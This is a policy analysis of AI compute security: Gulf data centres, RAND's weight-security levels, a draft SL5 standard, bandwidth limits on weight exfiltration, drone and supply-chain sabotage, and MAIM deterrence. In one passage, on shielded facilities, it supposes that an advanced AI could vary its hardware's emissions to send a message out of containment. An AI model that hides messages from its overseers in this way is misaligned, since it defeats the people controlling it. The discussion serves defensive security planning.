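Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports from Epoch AI's data that the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which implies a world total of about 73 million at the end of 2026. If American companies control three-quarters of that, they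 have about 55 million.

In the table, the lower figure for the end of 2026 covers the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and the upper figure adds Humain's approved chips and Microsoft's. The range for 2028 depends on whether American compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year or only doubles annually.

| | In the Gulf | Controlled by American companies | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, if the first 200 megawatts open on time | 0.25–0.36 million H100-equivalents | 55 million | 0.5–0.7 percent |
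| January 2028, with Stargate UAE's gigawatt complete | 2 million | 110–180 million | 1–2 percent |
| January 2028, if all 11 GW were complete | 22 million | 110–180 million | 12–20 percent |

Nobody expects the scenario in the last row by then, but it shows roughly what the announced plans would mean. The estimates are rough, and the label "American" fits some of the chips only loosely, since Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own those in Stargate UAE and OpenAI will only use them.

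On these figures, CSIS overstates how much the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI. If Iran destroyed the whole gigawatt in January 2028, American companies would lose about as much compute as they had added in one or two weeks of 2027. Theft of the best model would be far more serious, because a thief would need access to only one site that holds a copy.

OpenAI would depend on the Gulf much more than the United States does. If the company's compute grows 3.3-fold to fourfold a year from its December 2025 level of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Stargate UAE will provide 7 to 11 percent of it in January 2028. The Biden rule limited an American cloud company to placing 7 percent of its compute in any one country like the UAE, although the limit might not have applied here if G42 owns the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's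 compute would give a host country real influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off. The UAE will not have that much soon, but it could threaten to switch off close to a tenth of OpenAI's compute, and the company might then find it hard to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi.

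## Protecting model weights and research from theft

Keeping clusters in the United States protects them from seizure by a foreign host government, but it does less to stop spies, who can break in over the internet or get a job at a laboratory. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers the Harrises' 2025 investigation, which found that neither the laboratories nor their data centres could stop a capable state from stealing model weights.

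### RAND's five levels

How much protection a project needs depends on who might try to steal from it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level (SL) to stop each one. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
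|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
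| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate, but they start with access. RAND put both at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same. It also called for independent layers of defence, so that one failure would not expose the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since a laboratory with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer who has access to them.

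The top levels are less certain than they look in the table. RAND defines SL5 only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state.

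### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories, published a first attempt at detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their government has built up over decades. A billion dollars is about a thirtieth of what OpenAI's Abilene site cost, so a state might well think it worth spending.

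The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff screening.

That may be too late for the draft's main intended user, a laboratory close to automating AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and in January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, automated research will probably arrive before SL5 on the current path.

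Everything that handles a protected model runs on a network with no outside connection. The network can include several sites, even offices in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Inside that network, smaller isolated networks called **weight enclaves** hold the weights and the machines that train, run or study the model. Only software that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so researchers can't try out a few lines of code there. Outside the enclaves the rules are looser, and AI models can run experiments on confined machines. People and programs outside can query the protected model but can't read its weights.

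A model kept on a network with no internet connection cannot serve the public. A laboratory could keep its best model for internal research and sell weaker ones. This would suit a government-funded project better than a company that needs customers to pay for its clusters.

**Shielded facilities.** The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle highly classified intelligence. They have soundproof walls, no windows unless a safety code requires them, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Staff can't bring in phones or hold video calls. Metal shielding blocks the electromagnetic emissions that side-channel attacks measure. Racks that hold protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues also intend the shielding to contain the model itself, since an advanced AI could perhaps vary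 its hardware's emissions to send a message out.

In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor called the host loads data onto the AI chips and can often read their memory, which lets an attacker who controls the host copy the weights. The draft requires the AI chip to control its own memory and block the host from accessing it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only internally and encrypts them again before any data leaves.

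This is a strict form of confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the hardware works on data that the rest of the machine cannot see. Irregular, a security company that has published a paper on the subject with Anthropic, considers it promising for protecting weights. But existing chips fall short of the draft. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted area of the host processor, and their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would leak. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a project that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

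**Staff vetting.** The draft assigns every job to one of five tiers by access. All staff fill in a private version of the US security clearance form, and investigators also interview staff in the top two tiers and their referees. The company rescreens staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth and fifth must also give notice of travel.

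Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, so a single bribed employee can't carry them out. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a similar rule for its sensitive data after the Edward Snowden leaks.

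### How long a terabyte takes to leave

If all of this fails and an attacker controls the machines inside an enclave, the last barrier is hardware that limits how much data can leave each second. This limit works because large models are much bigger than the answers people need from them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to each laboratory, so the two rates here are only illustrations:

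| Limit | Thief uses the whole link | Thief hides in a tenth of the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 9 days |

A thief who used the whole link would need just over a week to copy the weights. This would block legitimate traffic, so somebody would notice, and the laboratory would have that long to find the leak. A thief who used a tenth of the link might escape notice, but the model would be out of date before the theft was complete. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve these times but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

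The bandwidth limit also restricts useful work. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1,600 bits a second. A 1-megabit-per-second link could carry the output of about 600 copies, and a 100-megabit link could carry that of about 60,000. The hundred million AI researchers that Aschenbrenner imagines would produce 160 gigabits a second, and a link that fast could carry the weights out in 50 seconds.

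The copies would therefore have to do most of their thinking inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves, combining results, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for a weaker model to carry out. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping theft. The arithmetic supports the first view if a project needs only short results from its models, and the second if people or monitoring systems outside the enclave need to read everything the models write.

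### Training across several sites

Training is harder to fit under the limit. When several sites train one model, each computes changes to the weights and combines them with the other sites' changes. In the simplest method, each exchange is about as large as the model. Over a 100-megabit-per-second link, one exchange of a terabyte would take 22 hours, whereas the chips in a single cluster typically exchange updates every few seconds.

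The draft does not let enclaves at different sites connect directly, on the grounds that even two encryption devices in a row may not protect a long-distance link from the strongest states. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

A courier who carries a terabyte a day moves as much data as a 93-megabit-per-second link. But with one delivery a day, a 100-day training run would have only about 100 exchanges, while a single cluster would make more than a million. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can make many attempts between updates. They also accept that their rule may make training across several sites impossible, and they have asked for better ideas.

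This matters for a national project because spreading training over several sites was its best way around the shortage of power at any one of them. Under the draft, a project that wanted to train on all 27 million of Berg and Ho's H100-equivalents would need about 18.5 GW at one site. A single site the size of the one OpenAI plans in New Mexico would give it about a fifth of that compute. The draft provides for protected cables between nearby buildings, so a very large campus could probably still use all its buildings for one training run.

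The rule does little harm once training is over, because a courier can take the finished model to each site on a drive and the copies can run separately.

### A data centre for finished models

A finished model is easier to protect, because the software that runs it can stay the same. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. Questions go in by one path and answers come out by another, so an intruder can't use a single connection both to send commands and to read the results. Engineers would prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components, and the rules for passing data between parts, do what they should.

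RAND called SL5 impossible, but two years later it says builders could start now with proven technology. The newer design is much easier to secure because it has limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit an intelligence agency with a few thousand analysts much better than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

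Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* when they worked out how to protect an AI data centre from attack by a state. They chose custom machines with fixed software and no networking, minimal on-site staff, and users who could wait for answers. They saw limited value in building a general-purpose data centre and then adding security controls.

A national project could run its AI researchers in such a facility, but it would have to train them elsewhere. Their experiments would also have to run elsewhere, because experimental code changes constantly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to build small secure sites first, partly so that models found to be dangerous only after training can be moved there in an emergency. He expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.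 A large AI data centre already costs that much without SL5 security, so the price alone shouldn't rule them out.

### Why methods are harder to guard

Limiting outgoing data does not protect algorithmic secrets. A page of text describing a new training method would pass through a 1-megabit link in a fortieth of a second, or an employee could memorize it. The method also exists in code, documents and chat messages across the company.

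In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's five security levels to algorithmic secrets. They find no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a party conversation.

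Of the 44 kinds of attack listed, 38 come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include drawing an employee into conversation, getting information from former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal secrets to employees who aren't supposed to know them.

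The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted spy can steal from only one. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work happens at approved sites, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ban on working in several compartments is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

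A laboratory that fears misuse of a particular dangerous model could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods only at SL2. This would be a mistake for a project meant to keep a lead. Stolen weights work immediately but go out of date, while a thief with enough chips and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered the methods more urgent to protect, because laboratories were already developing the ones AGI would need.

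### What security costs in speed

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cause little disruption, the third to cause noticeable friction, and the top two to change how a laboratory works. The experts they consulted mostly agreed on how burdensome the strictest measures would be and that they were needed to stop the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify that burden.

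The biggest drawback of strict security could be that it makes hiring harder. AI Frontiers points out that an ordinary government background check can take months or even years. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of them. An isolated location would drive others away. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota.

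Nevo replied that SL5 would affect only small groups, because most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to its best model's weights. That is a good answer for weights but not for methods, which nearly every researcher knows something about. The 2026 study of algorithmic secrets, which Nevo co-wrote, says that guarding them requires broader restrictions on daily work.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security will cause friction, but argues that the country is better off progressing at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results than progressing at full speed and having everything stolen. He wants all the laboratories to accept the same friction, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors.

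The argument works well on Parrack's numbers. A laboratory slowed by 10 percent loses about five weeks of progress a year. If he is right that extra compute makes a leading American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, the American laboratory could give up 47 percent of its speed before the rival matched its pace. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and a project that turned away everyone born in China would probably lose more than that through hiring alone. The slowdown is also worthwhile only if the security works, because otherwise the laboratory loses both research time and the secrets it was trying to protect.

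This favours starting with the measures that prevent the most theft for the least delay. Two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights would barely affect most researchers, while requiring them to live on site would affect them all.

### Whether companies can do this alone

Nevo doubts that the market will produce SL5. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and they fear falling behind if they pay for security that their competitors skip. Rules that applied to every laboratory would remove that fear without a national project. RAND has studied how such rules work in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

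A private company can't meet some of the requirements even if it is willing to pay for them. It can't use classified records to vet its staff, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. The NSA's strongest certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that provides. They describe their vetting system as the best approximation of government clearances that a private company can manage, but leave open whether it is good enough.

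Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and have private partners help run them, as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to stage attacks on important AI systems every three months. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, recommend a lighter approach in which AI laboratories voluntarily work with the NSA to detect threats and help the government test a small secure inference site.

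So far the US government has mostly worked on standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, looks for security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security sites.

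Companies can build isolated networks, sign their code and limit outgoing data on their own. They need the government's help mainly with vetting, counterintelligence and testing their defences against state-level attackers. This need strongly supports a partnership but does little to justify merging the laboratories, since the NSA could help five companies as well as it could help one. Government involvement also does not guarantee success. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies.

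### Where the laboratories stand

The laboratories have made some progress since 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights and required two people to authorise access to them. It did not claim these measures would stop the most capable states. Nevo complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any level for models with comparable risks.

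Security in practice has sometimes been weaker than the plans call for. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2.

By 2026 the security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies were helping with the SL5 draft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that they expected the work to take years. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If a national project began in 2027, as Aschenbrenner expected, a top-priority Chinese operation could probably steal its weights and methods during at least the first year.

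## Protecting clusters from sabotage and attack

Sabotage is meant to stop a cluster's machines, whereas copying a model's weights leaves them running. A saboteur doesn't need access to the weights, because chips need constant electricity and cooling, and the loss of either can idle thousands of undamaged chips.

Companies build very large sites partly to meet the needs of training and partly because one site is cheaper to power and run than ten. Stein (2026) argues in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that cheap drones are turning this concentration from a cost advantage into a security risk. A national project could take concentration to an extreme. The 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's calculation equal about half of what American companies will control at the end of 2026, and a training run using all of them might require putting them on a single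 campus.

Repairs could take a long time, because buyers already wait years for large transformers and gas turbines. Meanwhile the chips would be losing value. OpenAI's Abilene site costs $31.2 billion. If servers make up 65 percent of that, the share Google reports for its own spending, and last five years, six months without power would waste about $2 billion worth of their working life. A large transformer costs millions, so a few spares would cost little compared with that loss. However, manufacturers usually build them to order, and stockpiling spares would leave fewer for the utilities already waiting. A reserve shared by many sites would tie up fewer transformers, but the sites would have to use standard designs.

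### A $30,000 attack on a $2 billion site

Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators in November 2024, as part of an investigation that included more than 100 interviews. The site housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. One operator with first-hand experience of similar attacks estimated that destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000. When the visitors asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security said, "A year? Six months at least."

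A footnote gives a budget of under $30,000 for another attack, this one on a facility worth more than $2 billion. The brothers' headline estimate is therefore that $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion site for six months or more. Even at $30,000, the site would have cost more than 60,000 times as much as the attack.

The brothers sensibly redacted the attack methods, but as a result nobody outside the investigation can check whether the attacks would work or how many other sites have the same weakness. The cost estimate is one operator's judgement. It assumes that the attacker already has the necessary parts, and it leaves out the operator's years of training. The repair time is also an estimate, given on the spot, and the brothers accept that special government powers could shorten it considerably.

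The site was also small by current standards. At Colossus 2's chip prices, $2 billion buys about 62,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of what Colossus 2 holds. A larger site has more of every component, so the same attack might shut down only part of it. The estimate is best read as evidence that operators had not prepared for this kind of attacker. One operator said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

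This neglect may be partly because security plans have concentrated on theft. Harris and Harris point out that RAND's five security levels don't cover attacks meant to disable or destroy a cluster. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims in part to keep systems available, but its rules for buildings depend on whether the owner is worried about sabotage as well as theft.

Attention to physical security has grown since then. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 percent in 2024. Data centres have also been attacked. After Iran's strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers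 Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the drone attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

Russia had anticipated attacks on its data centres. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a decree in late August let the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators failed to protect it. Some data centres had begun to strengthen their defences, but much of the country's capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, within reach of Ukrainian drones.

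These attacks confirm that data centres are easy to damage, but because they took place in open wars, they are little evidence of whether China would attack one in Texas in peacetime. The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign states to physically attack data centres in the United States, and reports that opponents of AI have already used homemade explosives. Such a group could afford a $30,000 attack, but might lack the skill to carry it out.

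### Parts from China and Taiwan

A hostile state may be able to sabotage a cluster without visiting the site, by tampering with equipment before delivery. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They also state as fact that Chinese-made transformers have contained back-door electronics. Their source is a television network's news report, which is weak support for so serious a claim.

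American dependence on Chinese components is easier to establish. American Security Project names Chinese suppliers of printed circuit boards, cooling equipment and the optical transceivers that carry data between servers. American companies regularly buy all three products.

Harris and Harris are especially concerned about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, voltage and network connections, even when the server is off. These chips also have privileged access to the rest of the machine, which makes them valuable to a saboteur. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of them. The brothers expect China to be targeting ASPEED already, though they give no evidence that it has succeeded. Even if ASPEED's security is good, a single flaw in its chips could affect clusters all over the country.

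China could also do harm by delivering generators and transformers late. Within days of Stargate's unveiling, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, worth about $137 billion at the exchange rate, or $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. The brothers predict that waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" as China keeps more for itself. Deliberate delays would be hard to prove, because transformers are late everywhere.

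Inspecting equipment on arrival would catch some tampering, but a former intelligence official told the brothers that the only guaranteed defence is to control everything from the mine to the finished installation. Moving that much production to the United States or its allies would take years, and a project that waited for it would miss the 2027 or 2028 date Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Thiergart and colleagues offer a more practical approach. An organisation would rank its components by how much damage each could do, buy from approved manufacturers, use several suppliers where it could, and test for counterfeits and tampering. Management controllers would rank near the top, and Harris and Harris want a simple replacement for them that outsiders can easily audit. They suggest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund the work and that the government promise to buy the result. Recent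 Nvidia systems put the controller on a separate module, which should make it easier to replace.

Using several suppliers helps more against sabotage than against theft. If two companies each supply half of a project's controllers, a fault hidden in one company's chips disables only half the servers. But a spy trying to steal the model weights may need only one compromised machine with access to them, and a second supplier gives that spy another company to infiltrate.

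### Designing for an attack

Harris and Harris want people who have carried out such operations for governments to help design new data centres and then try to break into them. They recommend starting with prototypes as small as one AI chip, or a group of eight with a simulated network, because a team can build and attack these quickly. Designers would then build larger versions that correct the weaknesses the attackers found. The government would pay for several designs and accept that some would fail.

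The highest standard of security is hard to achieve by pooling clusters that companies already have. Nobody designed those sites for a national project, and the brothers doubt that owners could upgrade them to that standard. A government that took them over would save construction time but inherit their weak points and Chinese parts. It could still add cheap protections against the cheapest attacks, which would be worthwhile even if no project began.

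The brothers want attacks to be traceable, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. They don't expect to make a site impregnable, but making it harder to attack also makes attacks easier to trace. If a few people with $30,000 can close a site, a foreign state can use agents it can easily disown, whereas an attack that takes a large team and months of preparation gives American intelligence a better chance of finding out who was responsible.

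Tracing an attack would still take time, and domestic extremists make it harder. China could disguise its own attack as theirs, and a government in a tense race might blame China for an attack by Americans. A threat to retaliate deters only attackers who expect investigators to identify them.

Federal law requires little of this. The government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency. AI data centres don't have a sector of their own, and no general federal rule requires screening the people who work in them. The American Security Project wants to make them the 17th sector, with minimum standards for physical and computer security. It estimates that the necessary defences would cost $2 billion by 2030, which is about what the four big technology companies spend in a day.

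ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) proposes a broader sector that would also cover AI models and chip manufacturing. Designation would put one agency in charge of mapping the industry, sharing warnings and developing standards. ARI also asks Congress to authorize minimum standards, because designation alone would not require anyone to strengthen a building.

The utilities that serve a cluster need protection too. The American Security Project recounts that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations, including a small utility in Massachusetts where the hackers went unnoticed for ten months. American officials believe that China wanted to be able to disrupt these networks in a war over Taiwan. Similar access could let China cut off a cluster's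 power without attacking the site itself.

### Superintelligence Strategy

The Harrises expect rivals to sabotage a national project, and they want the project to work with intelligence operations that would disrupt similar projects abroad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could keep the peace if every major power could make them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, they assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Building it takes enormous clusters, which rivals can find and disable. Rivals will therefore, in their view, sabotage any bid for dominance, and a country that expects this has reason not to make one.

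Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage would begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They say it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

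On this view, a national project in the desert is a bad idea because satellites would see it and rivals would know what to hit. Moving the clusters underground would be slow and expensive, partly because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and letting countries verify what their rivals' data centres are doing.

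Unlike the Harrises, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A project that no one could sabotage would look to China like a successful bid for dominance. But MAIM requires that a major power be able to stop a project, not that a handful of extremists be able to do so for $30,000. The cheap protections should therefore fit both sets of advice, while an underground cluster with its own air defences would not.

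### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that sabotage is enough of a punishment to deter a government from racing. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let *V* be the value a government places on winning, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* any further cost of being sabotaged. Racing is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qC*, and stopping is worth zero. If *C* is zero, racing is better whenever there is any chance of success. At a 90 percent chance of sabotage, *C* must be more than a ninth of *V* for stopping to be better.

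Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *C* would be substantial. A government determined to keep racing would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and rivals would respond with harsher measures. Physical strikes would also destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. But a government that believes superintelligence brings lasting dominance will put *V* far above the price of a cluster. The more firmly it believes this, the harder it is to deter, unless it also fears losing control of what it builds.

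Rivals also have to find a project before they can attack it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests that a country could hide its data centres or spread the work among many sites, and could rebuild or move its training elsewhere after an attack. These defences are more plausible for later systems than for a project in the next few years, because an 18.5 GW cluster would be almost impossible to hide and hard to replace while turbines and transformers remain scarce. Hiding will become easier if better algorithms reduce the compute required.

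Seeing a cluster doesn't show what its chips are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to judge progress because a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less compute than they expected. A government could miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake a new cloud service for one and attack it.

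False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. To use made-up numbers, suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year. Suppose also that American intelligence would detect 80 percent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be genuine. The same problem arises whenever real bids are rare compared with mistakes. A cautious government would wait for more evidence, but waiting is dangerous if the rival is close to success.

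Hendrycks and Khoja propose a clearer warning sign, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own rather than only helping human researchers. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. The critic David Abecassis thinks it might take days or weeks. AI already does part of the research at most laboratories, so to detect a recursion, a rival would also have to learn how much human researchers still contribute, and satellite images cannot show this.

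Escalation is the most serious danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took that seriously, they might hesitate to sabotage an American cluster. If they attacked anyway and the United States carried out its threat, the result could be much worse than losing the race to AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, and that countries would be safer if they discussed in advance what they would attack and why.

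*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists unanswered questions, including how a country could show that its strikes would hit only data centres and not cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Good computer security would then remove the options least likely to start a war. This is a drawback of the security that a national project needs against theft, but it is hardly a reason to leave the weights unprotected.

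Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, while developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive attack. A resilient industry would give China less to gain from a strike, and it wouldn't give China the strong reason to attack that a single project far ahead of everyone else would.

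### One site or several

A government can make a project more resilient by dividing its chips among several places. Suppose that each site has a 10 percent chance of a successful attack, and that attacks are independent of each other:

| | One site | Ten equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one successful attack | 10 percent | 65 percent |
| Average share of compute lost | 10 percent | 10 percent |
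| Chance of losing at least half the compute | 10 percent | 0.2 percent |

Ten sites would suffer attacks more often than a single giant site and lose the same amount on average, but they would almost never lose enough to end the project. Spare capacity would also be cheaper. American Security Project says that full fault tolerance means duplicating a whole system, including its AI hardware. This would double the cost of a single giant site, whereas an eleventh site could replace any one of the ten and would add only a tenth to the cost.

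The calculation overstates the benefit of dispersal, because a capable state could attack several sites at once, as Iran did in the Gulf. A hidden fault in a component the sites share, such as their management controllers, could also shut them all down. Each site would need its own guards and defences as well, so a project with a fixed security budget might protect each of ten sites less well than it could protect one.

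If the sites were linked for a single training run, an attack on one could interrupt the work at all of them. The developer could resume from the last saved copy of the weights, provided its software could run without the missing site. A 100-day run that lost one of ten sites at the start would then take 11 days longer, whereas an attack that closed a single giant site would delay the run by six months or more.

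However, the links between sites are exposed to espionage. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even dark fibre (otherwise idle optical cable reserved for private use) is highly vulnerable to established methods of state attack. The draft SL5 standard is so strict about such links that it may rule out training across distant sites. Keeping copies of the weights at several sites would protect a model from destruction but give thieves more places to steal it from. A project therefore needs to decide whether theft or sabotage is the greater concern before it can choose the safest layout.

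The project could avoid the long-distance links by building several large sites that train separately. If it built five, each would have 5.4 million H100-equivalents and be only slightly larger than the site OpenAI plans in New Mexico. In 100 days, each could do a training run about 70 times as large as Grok 4's. The largest run would be a fifth of what the project could manage with all its chips together, which would set the project back about 14 months if training runs grow fourfold a year.

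Splitting compute across five sites would be a serious drawback for a project that needs one enormous training run to reach AGI. It would matter much less for a project that uses most of its compute for experiments and for running copies of finished models, and an attacker would have to shut down all five sites to stop such a project.

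## Combining construction at home with chip export controls

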